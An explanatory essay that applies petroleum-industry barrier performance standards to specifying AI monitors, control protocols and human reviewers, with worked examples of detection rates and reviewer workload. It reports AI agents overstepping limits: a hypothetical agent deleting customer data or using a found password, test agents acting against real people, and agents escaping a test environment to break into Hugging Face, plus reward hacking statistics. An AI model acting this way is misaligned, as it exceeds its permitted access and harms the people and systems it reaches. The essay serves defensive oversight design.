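# Barrier performance standards as a template for specifying AI monitors and control layers

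## Safety barriers, performance standards and AI monitors

A safety barrier is a measure that detects, stops or limits a harmful chain of events once normal safe operation has failed. On an oil platform, gas detectors, emergency shutdown valves, fire walls and lifeboats are all barriers. Companies in high-hazard industries set out how well each barrier system must work in a document called a performance standard, and they check the system against it for as long as the plant runs. *Assurance and Verification Practitioner’s Guide*, by Richardson and Bowker of the consultancy Atkins, gives the example of a fixed firewater system, whose standard sets the flow and pressure that the pumps must deliver, how available they must be, and what protection the key parts need.

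AI developers now rely on protections that look similar. An AI monitor is a model or classifier that reads another model's actions, outputs, reasoning or internal activity and flags what looks wrong, so that software or a person can step in. Companies, outside evaluators and governments already run such monitors during training, testing and deployment, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. Formal standards for them are further off. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it hopes to help establish best practice that could later inform technical standards, but does not seek to mandate requirements for developers.

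A standard for AI monitors and control layers could use the Norwegian petroleum industry's format, which the industry's regulator has been refining since 2002. A company using it must state what each protection is for, what it consists of and how to check that it works.

### Barriers and the design they supplement

Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil (called the Petroleum Safety Authority, or PSA, until 2024), sets out its rule on barriers in Section 5 of its Management Regulations. The current wording, in Havtil's *§ 5 Barriers*, dates from 2015. Barriers must at all times be able to identify conditions that can lead to failures, hazards and accidents, reduce the chance of these occurring and developing, and limit the harm. A company that needs more than one barrier must keep them sufficiently independent of each other. Staff must know which barriers exist, what each is for, what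 performance the company requires of it, and which barriers are out of order or weakened. The company must repair those barriers or compensate for them.

PSA's *Principles for barrier management in the petroleum industry* (2017), the third version of a text usually called the Barrier Memorandum, explains what the regulator means by all this. It has no legal force and adds no requirements. It mainly clarifies the difference between barriers and what PSA calls the "safe and robust solution", meaning the technical, organisational and operational choices that prevent problems at a plant, which fall under Section 4 of the regulations. Roughly, the right grade of steel in a pipe is part of the solution, while the gas detector above the pipe is a barrier. An earlier text of the regulations, still on Havtil's website, put both requirements in a single section, separated only by the words "in addition".

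One reason PSA separates barriers from the safe and robust solution is the accident record. The memorandum opens with a list that runs from the capsizing of the Alexander L. Kielland in 1980, which killed 123 people, through Piper Alpha and Deepwater Horizon to two Norwegian incidents in 2015. In these cases, PSA writes, the safe and robust solution proved inadequate, and barriers also failed, fell short or were missing. A company that counts good design as one of its barriers therefore counts the same protection twice, and has no separate protection if the design proves inadequate.

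The other reason is practical. Many people in the industry had come to regard anything that might help prevent an incident or limit damage as a barrier, and it is hard to write a verifiable requirement for such a wide class. PSA reserves the term for elements with a specific role in the barrier function, which excludes many useful things, such as written procedures. The Norwegian safety researcher Sklet (2006) surveyed the literature in *Safety barriers* and found no common definition. Specialists disagreed about what a barrier was, companies struggled to know how to comply, and the regulator struggled to manage its own rules. PSA issued the first version of its memorandum in 2011, nine years after the requirement it explains.

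The line is still less sharp in practice than in the memorandum. Under Section 5, barriers may also reduce the possibility of failures "occurring", which sounds like what Section 4 covers. *Annex K* (Hostrup, 2026), a presentation on barrier management for marine systems and offshore structures, lists containment first among the oil company Equinor's performance standards. Containment means keeping the oil and gas inside the pipes and vessels to begin with.

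### From function to requirement: a gas leak

PSA describes a barrier as a hierarchy. The barrier function, which is the task the barrier performs, is at the top, and large functions split into sub-functions. The barrier elements are below these. They are the equipment, people and actions that carry out the function, and each element has its own performance requirements and performance-influencing factors.

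The memorandum's worked example starts from the function "reduce explosion risk". A platform can do this by keeping leaks short and small, by preventing gas from building up into a cloud, by lowering the force of an explosion, or by building the area to withstand one. Keeping leaks short and small divides further into detecting the leak, isolating the leaking segment of pipe and reducing the pressure in it. Equipment first appears at this level. Reducing the pressure takes push buttons, valves and the fire-and-gas logic, which is the control system that turns detector signals into actions. If a control room operator has to start the process by hand, the operator is also part of the barrier.

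When detectors pick up a gas leak in an area, the system automatically disconnects whatever could ignite the gas and shuts down production. The control room operator can then relieve the pressure manually by using the panel to send a command to relief valves, which send the gas through a drum to the flare stack. The automatic response is purely technical, but the manual pressure relief needs all three kinds of element that PSA distinguishes. The panel, valves, drum and stack are technical elements, the operator is an organisational element, and the operator's actions to start the pressure relief are an operational element.

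PSA sums up the scheme, which separates people from their actions, in the question "Who does what with which equipment". Each part calls for a different kind of requirement. For the "who", a company can require specific competence, attendance at drills and availability. For the "what", it can require a response time and criteria for when to act. For the equipment, it can require capacity or audible alarms. In its audits, PSA had found that companies described the equipment but identified the human contribution only to a limited extent, and this was one of its reasons for rewriting the memorandum.

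A performance requirement must be verifiable, but it need not be a number. PSA notes that attending a course is not always enough, because someone must also assess the competence gained. Companies normally base numerical requirements on the most serious incident, the one that demands the largest capacity or the shortest mobilisation time. For safe evacuation, the overall requirement is the time it takes to get everyone off safely, and the requirements for lifeboats, alarms, drills and warning criteria fall under it.

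Performance-influencing factors are conditions that change how well a barrier works without being barriers themselves. Typical examples are fatigue, workload, poor visibility and badly designed screens. Some can disable a barrier completely. In bad enough weather, for example, a crew cannot launch the boat that picks up a person who has fallen overboard. PSA wants companies to know beforehand when they cannot expect a barrier to work, which they could not learn from a description of what the boat can do in good weather.

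Some companies group the requirements by system into performance standards, and PSA says these documents should also show where one barrier meets others. According to Hostrup's summary, each clause of NORSOK S-001, the Norwegian industry's standard for technical safety, is a generic performance standard with five headings: the barrier's role, its interfaces with other barriers, the utilities it needs (such as a power supply), functional requirements, and requirements for surviving an accident.

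### Where the four properties come from

None of these Norwegian texts lists functionality, integrity, independence and survivability together. In the memorandum, PSA lists three barrier properties: functionality, integrity and robustness. Functionality is the effect a barrier has on the chain of events, assuming it is present. Integrity is the ability to be in place and intact at all times. Robustness includes both the ability to withstand situations somewhat different from the intended ones and the ability to survive the accident itself, which is survivability.

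The requirement for independence comes from the law. In the guideline to Section 5, Havtil explains that this means a single fault or incident should not be able to impair several important barriers at once. Independence would not fit easily in the memorandum's list, because the three properties there describe individual barrier elements and independence is a relation between barriers. For example, a valve can perform well on every individual measure and still depend on the same power cable as its backup valve. Neither Norwegian list is exhaustive. The guideline has a longer one, which includes capacity, reliability, accessibility, efficiency, the ability to withstand loads, integrity and robustness.

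British offshore regulation developed a similar set after the fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in July 1988. The rules that followed centred on "safety-critical elements", which are parts of an installation whose failure could contribute substantially to a major accident or whose purpose is to prevent or limit one. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE)'s official code on fire and explosion, *Prevention of fire and explosion, and emergency response on offshore installations* (2016), states that performance standards may describe functionality, survivability, reliability and availability, and should be measurable and auditable. HSE uses "performance standard" to mean a single statement of required performance, close to what PSA calls a performance requirement. HSE also allows standards for procedures, which PSA does not count as barrier elements. Once equipment is in service, the standards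 are also used to check its condition. HSE's note to inspectors, *Safety critical elements good repair and condition*, describes them as a common test of whether an element is still in good condition.

The fifth British property, interaction, came from industry. HSE reviewed safety equipment between 2004 and 2007 and concluded that independent verification was not achieving what people expected. Step Change in Safety, a body that represents the workforce, employers and the regulator, responded with a guide that added interaction to the other four properties, giving the acronym FARSI. Richardson and Bowker define interaction as how one element depends on others to operate, or otherwise interacts with them. The third edition of the Energy Institute's *Guidelines for management of safety critical elements (SCEs)* (2020) keeps all five properties and calls the last one "interactions and dependencies".

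| Property | Norwegian source | Nearest British term |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Functionality, in PSA's memorandum | Functionality |
| Integrity | Integrity, in the memorandum | Availability and reliability |
| Independence | "Sufficient independence", in Havtil's Section 5 | Interactions and dependencies, in part |
| Survivability | One half of robustness, in the memorandum | Survivability |

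The two countries agree closely on functionality and survivability. On integrity, the British list separates availability from reliability, whereas PSA's "in place and intact" has to cover both. A fire pump has an availability problem if it spends two weeks a year in the workshop, and a reliability problem if it is ready all year but fails to start one time in fifty. The distinction is worth keeping for software, which can be running without doing its job.

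The main difference is in the row for independence. HSE's code tells operators to identify and account for cases where the action of one safety system may inhibit the performance of another. The industry format adds a record of which elements depend on which. The Norwegian rule, Section 5, goes further, in that one fault should not disable several important barriers. An operator could complete a dependency matrix showing that two barriers depend on one cable and still satisfy the industry format, but the shared cable is a defect under Section 5. The Norwegian version is the stronger starting point for a template, although its term "sufficient" leaves open how much independence is enough. The amount matters because barriers that share a weakness protect less well than their separate failure rates suggest.

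Sklet instead lists five attributes: functionality or effectiveness, reliability or availability, response time, robustness, and a description of the event that triggers the barrier. Response time can go under functionality without much loss. The triggering event is easier to forget, and a requirement that omits it specifies little, because a detector that works well for one gas may be useless for another. PSA covers this earlier in its process by having companies identify the failure, hazard and accident situations before they choose barriers.

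### AI monitors, trusted models and control protocols

PSA's appendix already applies the scheme beyond valves and pumps. In one example, surveillance cameras must detect a person crossing a particular zone at a set speed, even at night or in fog and rain. The guards watching the screens must verify an alarm and, where relevant, notify the police within two minutes. PSA adds that the principles are equally relevant to cyber security. The arrangement would be close to an AI monitor if an AI agent replaced the person being filmed and a second model replaced the guard.

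An AI agent works through long tasks largely on its own, running commands, editing files and using the internet. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that language models now commonly review an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, alongside traditional security and network monitoring. The aim is to stop the agent before it can cause harm, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The model that runs the agent is the monitored model. Its monitorability is how well an observer can tell what it is doing from the evidence it leaves. This is a property of the monitored model more than of the monitor.

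In AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), monitoring prevents harm by detecting concerning behaviour and then triggering automated safeguards or human review. Without such a response, a monitor cannot stop anything. The control protocol is the rule that connects the monitor's verdict to the response. It determines whether an action goes ahead, the software blocks it, or a person has to decide.

Suppose a company runs an online shop and asks a coding agent to speed up a slow sales report. The agent reads the code, tries a few changes and then issues a command that would make the report faster by deleting a table of old customer orders. Before the command reaches the database, a monitor reads it together with the original task and the agent's reasoning, and scores how wrong it looks from 0 to 100. The company's control protocol runs commands that score below 30, blocks those above 80 and holds the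 rest for the engineer on call. The deletion scores 74, so it goes to the engineer, who sees that nobody asked for any data to be deleted and rejects it.

The company also has to choose which model to use as the monitor. It could use the most capable one available, perhaps a copy of the agent's own model. Or it could use a trusted model, one that the company judges unlikely to work against oversight, often because it is less capable. The trusted model may then miss things that a stronger one would see. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that a weak monitor caught more of a strong agent's misbehaviour when it had more computation to spend on each judgement. Access to the agent's reasoning helped further and increased the benefit of the extra computation. These results don't show that a weak monitor can equal a strong one, but they suggest that a specification should state how long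 the monitor runs and what it can read, as well as which model it uses.

The distinction between barriers and safe design also applies to a recent AI incident. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing for cyber capabilities took sustained action against real people, well outside their task. AISI paused its riskiest tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes AISI made before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, a reassessment of how it designs the tests and their environments, and real-time monitoring of the runs. Better test design makes a repeat less likely to begin, and the monitoring serves as a barrier if one begins anyway.

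The hierarchy fits the online shop fairly well. The barrier function is to keep harmful commands from running, and it divides into detecting such a command, holding it and deciding what to do with it. The monitor and the software that holds the command are technical elements. The engineer on call is an organisational element, and reading the held command and deciding what to do with it is an operational one. The control protocol plays the same role as the fire-and-gas logic. A performance requirement might be that the engineer decides on a held command within ten minutes, and one performance-influencing factor is how many other commands are waiting for review that evening.

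It is easy to fit a monitor into the hierarchy, but harder to tell whether the petroleum vocabulary can specify a monitor and its control protocol, property by property, precisely enough for someone other than their builder to check them. Monitors are software, but the Energy Institute already counts computer programs among a plant's safety-critical elements. The limited evidence on how well monitors work is a stronger objection. AISI describes many monitoring techniques as new and their efficacy and limits as poorly understood. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, acknowledges that monitors that read a model's reasoning miss some misbehaviour, as does every other known method of oversight. Imperfection alone would not rule out a standard, since no gas detector is perfect either. METR expects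 measurements of monitor performance to help determine how much monitoring a powerful agent needs, but a performance requirement is only as good as the test used to check it.

The vocabulary itself is also difficult to apply to AI monitors. PSA treats equipment and people separately because they are good at different things. Equipment is always in place and handles many signals quickly, but it copes badly with situations nobody defined in advance. People can notice new patterns and judge unforeseen situations, but they are slow and make mistakes. An AI monitor is equipment that a company installs to do the kind of work people are good at. PSA asks what a camera can pick out in fog and whether a guard's training was effective. Both questions apply to a monitor that has to tell a reckless deletion from a routine one.

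## Which AI safeguards count as barriers

PSA's warning about calling every helpful measure a barrier also applies to AI safety. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) includes a bow-tie analysis of humans losing control of a powerful AI agent. A bow-tie shows the causes of an accident on one side, its consequences on the other and the barriers in between. The preventive barriers here are limits on computing resources, tools for interpreting a model's internals, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. All of these may help, but nobody can state what share of an agent's harmful actions a red-team exercise must stop, because the exercise is usually over before the agent starts work. Developers have not settled on a narrower list either. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) found that they vary more in how they define risk controls than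 in their capability levels or evaluation strategies.

PSA's test for a barrier element also excludes the safe job analysis, in which a crew goes through the risks of a task before starting. This holds even when the crew uses the analysis to decide which temporary barriers to set up.

### The SINTEF method for cybersecurity

Norwegian researchers have already applied this test to software. In *Cybersecurity Barriers and Performance Requirements*, Øien, Jaatun and Thieme (2025) describe a method, developed at the research institute SINTEF, for protecting industrial control and safety systems against cyberattack. The method is the closest precedent for AI because many of the protections are software and the threat may be an adversary who reacts to them. Two companies in the industry had added cybersecurity to the 20 to 25 performance standards they already used for safety, but the new standards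 covered security measures of every kind. The security guidelines behind them rarely used the word "barrier", and a literature review found no definition of a cybersecurity barrier.

The method has nine steps:

1. Choose the relevant security standards or guidelines and extract their requirements.
2. Classify each requirement as normal operation, barrier or performance-influencing factor.
3. Select the requirements classified as barriers.
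4. Turn these into barrier functions and barrier elements.
5. Select the barriers that are relevant to the particular plant.
6. Add verifiable performance requirements.
7. Adapt the performance requirements to the plant and its zones.
8. Meet them, with regular checks, to comply with Section 5 of the Management Regulations.
9. Meet all the other security requirements too, to comply with a separate regulation on cybersecurity.

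Step 2 requires most of the judgement. A measure is part of normal operation if it helps a company keep control, and a barrier if it helps the company regain control after something abnormal happens. A requirement can belong to more than one class.

Øien and colleagues illustrate the sorting with three neighbouring malware requirements from IEC 62443, a series of international standards for industrial control system security. Checking that a component is free of malware before use is normal operation. Malware protection on the running system is a barrier, because it detects malicious code and prevents it from executing. Testing that protection and promptly installing the files it uses to recognise new malware are performance-influencing factors.

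They sorted two parts of the standard in full. They judged 34 of 87 requirements to be related to barriers in the part on security programmes for plant owners, and 28 of 51 in the part on system security, where they left out most of the optional enhancements. They classed much of what security staff rely on every day, including authentication, screen locks and background checks, as normal operation. These measures are still compulsory under step 9 if the owner has chosen to follow the standard, because the sorting only determines which measures need performance requirements under Section 5.

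The researchers' most useful finding for AI is that security standards usually require a measure to exist but seldom specify how well it must work. The malware requirement, for example, requires the owner to have policies for installing, running and maintaining the protection, but does not set how much malware it must catch. A company could therefore fully comply with the standard and still fall short of Section 5, a gap that Step 6 fills.

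In one simplified example, a control system must make daily backups with 90% reliability. The owner checks ten backups from the last two weeks. The status is green if no more than one failed, yellow if two to four failed, and red if five or more failed. Yellow and red both mean that the barrier is impaired. The point of this check is that an outsider could repeat it, but ten backups are a small sample. If failures are independent, a system with exactly 90% reliability would fail to get green about 26% of the time, and one with only 80% reliability would still get green about 38% of the time.

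The method also depends on expert judgement. Øien and colleagues define a cybersecurity barrier as a measure intended to detect abnormal conditions, prevent them from developing into cyberattack situations, or limit the damage from an attack. They acknowledge that this definition alone doesn't determine which measures qualify. The Bridge's earlier article *A Barrier-based Approach to Cyber Security in Critical Infrastructures* (2023) treats blocking portable media as normal operation, while Øien and colleagues put a similar requirement in two classes, one of which is barriers. They also assume that the standards contain every barrier a plant needs. This is a bigger assumption for AI, which has no mature standard to extract requirements from. A developer could start from accident scenarios instead, but might miss some.

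### Sorting nine AI safeguards

| Safeguard | Class | Closest counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Normal operation | The right grade of steel |
| Refusal training | Normal operation, and arguably a barrier against misuse | Access control |
| Sandboxing | Normal operation and barrier | The structure of a platform |
| AI monitor | Barrier element, if its verdict triggers a response | Intrusion detection |
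| Human reviewer | Barrier element, if the review handles an abnormal event | Control room operator |
| Readable reasoning | Performance-influencing factor | Visibility for a camera |
| Red-teaming | Performance-influencing factor, or support for normal operation | Testing of malware protection |
| Usage policy | Normal operation | Written procedure |
| Shutdown procedure | Not a barrier element, though it describes several | Written procedure |

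Alignment training shapes a model to pursue what its developer intends. It affects every session, whether or not anything goes wrong, so it is part of normal operation, not a barrier. A well-trained agent may also correct itself, for example by noticing halfway through a task that it is about to delete the wrong files. This protects the files, but the protection comes from the same training that failed to prevent the mistake, so a developer who lists it as a barrier is counting the training twice.

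Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline dangerous requests, is better classed as normal operation than as a barrier when the hazard is the agent's own conduct. For misuse, a developer could reasonably put it in both classes. A malicious request is an abnormal event, which is a reason to call refusal training a barrier, but the Bridge's treatment of access control suggests that it is normal operation. Locks and logins deal with everybody every day, including employees who make honest mistakes, so they are normal operation, and the barrier is the system that detects intruders who get past them. A model likewise handles every request, and declining is one of its ordinary responses. A developer who uses both classes would need to specify how often the model must refuse.

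A sandbox is a closed computing environment in which an agent can run code without reaching other systems. A developer can treat it as partly normal operation and partly a barrier. Choosing which files and services the agent gets for its task is normal operation. The boundary's ability to hold when the agent tries to go further is a barrier, and its performance requirement might list the connections it must block. PSA treats the structure of a platform similarly. The structure is mainly part of the safe and robust solution, since no activity could take place without it, but it is also a barrier element when it has to stay standing after a ship hits the platform. PSA would call the sandbox boundary a passive barrier, meaning one that needs no activation. It normally prefers passive barriers to active ones, and automatic activation to activation by a person, which would rank the sandbox ahead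 of the monitor and the monitor ahead of the reviewer.

The class of an AI monitor depends on how its output is used. *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* (Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen, 2025), written by Equinor employees, makes a similar distinction for AI on oil installations. It counts an AI application as a technical barrier element if the application intervenes in an accident, for instance by shutting down equipment. It treats an application that helps operators diagnose a problem while alarms flood the control room as a factor in how well the operators perform. By the same logic, a monitor that pauses a suspicious session is a barrier element, while one that only summarises sessions for a reviewer influences the reviewer's performance. A monitor whose scores are only logged resembles the audit logs that The Bridge places under normal operation. The same model could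 do all of these jobs, so a specification has to cover the monitor's use as well as its software.

A similar distinction applies to people. An engineer who routinely approves every code change is part of normal operation, while a reviewer who handles flagged sessions is an organisational barrier element. The reviewer also needs a performance standard. Bunn, Dunford and Marshall (2025), in *Understanding and managing the non-technical elements of the major accident barrier model*, argue that a barrier element without one loses credibility and may be no more than a general safeguard. As HSE inspectors, they found that UK offshore operators generally lacked such standards for tasks that people perform. Ringstad and colleagues think AI risk management relies too heavily on humans as the ultimate barrier and assumes that human oversight is feasible.

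Readable reasoning is a performance-influencing factor rather than a barrier, because it affects how much a monitor can detect, much as fog affects a surveillance camera, but stops nothing by itself. It can still have a requirement, since the SINTEF method allows indirect performance requirements, such as a competence requirement for the person who makes the backups. A developer could similarly count a monitor as impaired once more than a set share of the agent's reasoning is unreadable.

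Red-teaming corresponds to the testing in the malware example. If testers attack the monitor, they find out how well a barrier works and where to improve it. If they attack the model before release, the developer can use the results to improve the model's training, and training is part of normal operation. Neither exercise stops an agent that is already misbehaving.

The usage policy and the shutdown procedure are documents, not barriers. Honest users follow a usage policy in the course of normal work. When a user breaks it, detecting the breach and suspending the account are barrier functions, and the policy supplies the criterion for acting. A shutdown procedure is easier to mistake for a barrier because shutting down an agent is a barrier function. The barrier elements are the person authorized to stop the agent, the act of stopping it and the switch used to do so. Bunn and colleagues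 found that most operators label some procedures safety-critical but rarely link them to a performance standard. For an AI developer, that standard would include the time from the decision to stop the agent until its last process ends.

### Presence or performance in current rules

The main rules to check are in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily follow to comply with the AI Act. Within the code, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers severe risks from the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed it would concern only about 5 to 15 companies. The EU's AI Office gained powers to enforce the underlying obligations on 2 August 2026 and sent model providers its first formal requests three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

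Measure 5.1 of the chapter requires companies to adopt safety mitigations that are "appropriate", which includes being "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", but it gives no figures for either term. It lists eight examples of mitigations, which can be sorted quickly using the SINTEF categories. Monitoring and filtering a model's inputs and outputs is a barrier. Cleaning the training data, changing the model's behaviour, giving access in stages and using techniques that guarantee safe behaviour are all normal operation. The example on safe ecosystems of AI agents is mixed, because it covers both identification for agents and tools for monitoring incidents. The example on emerging techniques includes transparency into a model's reasoning, which is a performance-influencing factor. The last example, tools for other companies to use, could fit any category, depending on the tools.

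Like the EU chapter, Norway's Section 5 contains no figures, but a Norwegian company has to set performance requirements for its own barriers and know which ones fall short. The EU chapter requires companies to define measurable tiers of risk, based mainly on what a model is capable of. For each tier, they need only give a high-level description of the mitigations they would adopt. Companies therefore have to set measurable thresholds for the hazard but not for the safeguards.

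The chapter requires companies to do more than have mitigations in place. They must test how far their mitigations work as planned, whether anyone has circumvented them and how likely their effectiveness is to change. They must report the mitigations' limitations to the AI Office and allow a safety margin for mitigations that fail. They must also list foreseeable conditions under which their case for acceptable risk would no longer hold. A developer could list its monitor's detection rate falling below a set minimum, which would come close to a performance requirement, but the chapter does not oblige it to do so.

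Some of the security provisions are more exact. Companies must encrypt stored model parameters with at least 256-bit security, where appropriate, and check at least every six months who has access to unreleased parameters. They must also name the attackers they aim to withstand, including groups roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. For detection and containment, the text again requires only that safeguards be in place. Companies must have intrusion detection tools on all networks and devices, a security team that responds in a "timely and effective manner", and sandboxes to reduce the risk of a model copying itself out. The text sets no detection rate, response time or pass mark for the sandbox.

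The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) deliberately left out key performance indicators, and its readers were told not to expect any in the final version. There is a reasonable case against setting a single number for every company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes limited evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses, and wide variation in what developers disclose about them, so a regulator could easily choose a bad number. The Norwegian approach does not need a single number, because each company sets its own requirement and has to show that it meets it.

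OpenAI takes a similar approach in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes its process for selecting safeguards before a deployment, in which OpenAI identifies ways to measure each safeguard's efficacy and sets a threshold for it. This is a rule about performance in the SINTEF sense, although its value to outsiders depends on whether they can see the thresholds and results.

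The EU rules on responsibility also don't settle who reads an alert. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains the four responsibilities that companies must allocate: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Most of these belong to boards, executives and auditors. PSA treats management as a performance-influencing factor, and Øien and colleagues replace its term "organisational element" with "human element" so that readers don't confuse management with the people who activate a barrier. A developer could appoint a chief risk officer and an audit committee, as the code encourages, without deciding who reads alerts at night.

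### The running example: one million sessions a month

Suppose an AI developer uses its own coding agents to write and test software. The agents run 1,000,000 sessions a month, each covering one task from the first instruction to the final result. Assume 20 of these sessions contain a serious unauthorised action. In one, an agent told to fix a failing test finds an employee's password in a settings file and uses it to log in to a live customer system, which the task did not require.

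The 20 sessions are an assumption for the arithmetic, since a real developer would know only about the cases it had found. That is one session in 50,000, or roughly one every day and a half. Each is a demand on the barrier, whose function is to detect the unauthorised action and stop it. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a broadly similar arrangement, with layers of automated monitoring for internal agents backed by human responders.

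PSA's question "who does what with which equipment" divides the function as follows.

| Sub-function | Who | Does what | With which equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the action | Nobody; automatic | – | Session records and AI monitor |
| Hold the session | Nobody; automatic | – | Software that applies the control protocol |
| Decide what to do | Reviewer on duty | Reads the session, then releases it or orders a stop | Alert and review screen |
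| Stop and contain | Security engineer on call | Ends the session, cancels the stolen password, restores damaged data | Access controls and backups |

The table leaves out the agent's alignment training and the limits on which systems it can normally reach. Both help keep the number of bad sessions down to 20, but neither helps handle a bad session once it has begun. The table also leaves out the reviewer's workload and the readability of the agent's reasoning, because these are performance-influencing factors.

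Requirements are easiest to write for the technical elements. For the reviewer, Bunn and colleagues cite six features of a good human performance standard from the Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors. The standard should state the goal in relation to the particular threat, who is involved, what competence each person needs, how quickly they must act, what counts as success, and how they carry out the most important operations.

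In this example, the goal would be to stop an unauthorised action before it causes lasting damage, which is more specific than "review alerts". The monitor detects, the reviewer decides and the security engineer acts. The reviewer must know the company's access rules well enough to recognise that the agent should not have used the password. The time limit runs from the moment the software holds the session. Success needs a tolerance, such as how many known bad cases the reviewer may wrongly release in a quarter. These cases are mixed in with the real alerts as a test. The critical operations include the handover between shifts, when a held session could be left waiting for a reviewer who has gone home.

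## Functionality: what a monitor must detect and how fast

Functionality requirements specify what a monitor must do when it is working: which events it must detect, how well it must distinguish them from harmless work, and how soon action must follow. The second requirement needs two figures, recall and the false-alarm rate. Recall is the share of bad sessions that the monitor flags, counting only those it sees, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless sessions that it flags.

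A company has to set the recall and false-alarm rate together. If the online shop lowered the scores at which its software acts, the software would catch more bad commands but also stop more harmless ones. A monitor that flags every session has perfect recall and is useless, so a recall figure means little without the false-alarm rate at the same setting.

### Naming the events

According to Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, the monitoring system that OpenAI described in March 2026 looks for behaviour that seems inconsistent with a user's intent or with the company's security and compliance rules. This is a reasonable instruction for a monitor but too loose for a performance requirement, because two people could read the same session and disagree about whether it contains such behaviour.

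In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber capabilities got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives a more specific list of the signs its monitors now look for, including deception, reward hacking (earning the reward for a task without doing what the task was meant to achieve), moving data out of the company, circumventing safeguards, sabotage and destructive behaviour.

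A standard that names an event must also define which cases count as that event. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts by three leading open-source models on three common tests for agents. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, counted cases in which a model reasoned about hidden tests or copied a solution from memory after being told to solve the problem itself. These are real faults, but few would justify waking an engineer. If the agents in the running example reward hacked at these rates and the company classed all of it as "serious unauthorised action", it would have at least 500,000 cases a month instead of 20.

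A narrower definition suits the example better. The event could be an agent using a password, permission or system it was not given for its task, or deleting, changing or copying out live customer data without being told to. Two testers with the task description and the session record should usually agree on whether that happened.

### The most serious incident

Norwegian companies normally base their numerical requirements on the most serious incident. For AI agents, the Hugging Face break-in is an obvious candidate. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers call it the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long worried about. But the immediate consequences were limited, and Booth points out that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. The worst incident so far is therefore a poor guide to the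 worst one a monitor may have to handle.

A leak on a platform can't release more gas than the pipes hold and the wells feed into them. For an agent, the limit depends on which systems it can reach and what it can do there, and the company knows both less exactly than engineers know their pipes and wells. OpenAI's agents started without direct internet access and ended up with administrator rights at another company. A more capable model can also change the limit even if the systems around it stay the same, so the company would have to choose its most serious incident again for each new model.

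One incident may not be enough to set both response time and capacity. Deleting a customer database can take seconds, so it is the incident to use for response time. A break-in by many agents over several days leaves more time, but responders may have to stop hundreds of sessions at once, so it is the better incident for capacity. PSA's wording allows this, since it mentions both capacity and mobilisation time.

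If a company took this too far and planned for the worst outcome anyone can imagine, no recall below 100% would look acceptable, and nobody could verify 100%. A more workable choice is to assume that the limits on an agent's access have failed, and plan for the worst it could do with the access it would then have. In the running example, this would be an agent that uses a stolen password to destroy or copy out live customer data. This is harsher than the intended access would suggest, but testers can still stage it on a copy of the system.

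### One real alarm in fifty

Suppose the monitor has 95% recall and flags 0.1% of harmless sessions. It flags 19 of the 20 serious sessions in a month and about 1,000 of the 999,980 harmless ones. The reviewers therefore receive about 1,019 alarms, of which 19, or just under 2%, are real.

The general formula for the share of alarms that are real is

R × B / (R × B + F × (1 − B))

where R is recall, F is the false-alarm rate and B is the base rate, meaning the share of all sessions that are bad. Here B is only 0.00002. When B is this small, the result depends almost entirely on F, as the following cases show for the same million sessions.

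| Recall | False-alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 19 | about 50,000 | 0.04% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 19 | about 1,000 | 1.9% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 20 | about 1,000 | 2.0% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 19 | about 100 | 16% |
| 80% | 0.01% | 16 | about 100 | 14% |

Perfect recall hardly changes the reviewers' work, but a tenfold cut in false alarms makes it far easier. Choosing between the original monitor and the one in the last row is difficult, because the latter raises 900 fewer false alarms a month but misses three more serious sessions.

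The base rate also explains why a monitor can look more accurate in a test than in use. If half the sessions in a test set are bad, a monitor with 95% recall and a 0.1% false-alarm rate will produce alarms that are 99.9% real. On the company's own traffic, 98% of the same monitor's alarms are false. A performance standard should therefore set recall and the false-alarm rate, which don't depend directly on how many bad cases the testers include. The share of alarms that are real should then be calculated from those two rates and the company's own estimate of how rare bad sessions are.

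### What the alarms demand of reviewers

About a thousand alarms a month is one every 42 minutes, day and night. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them takes about 255 hours, which is less than two full-time jobs. But covering every hour of the week takes at least four or five people, and if alarms arrive at random, about one in three will come in while the reviewer on duty is busy with another.

The greater difficulty is monotony. A reviewer on an eight-hour shift sees about 11 alarms, and about four shifts in five contain no real one. A reviewer who released every session without reading it would be right 98% of the time. This is the reason to mix known bad cases into the queue and to set a requirement on the whole chain as well as on the monitor. If the monitor has 95% recall and reviewers recognise 90% of the real alarms they receive, together they catch about 86% of bad sessions, or 17 out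 of 20.

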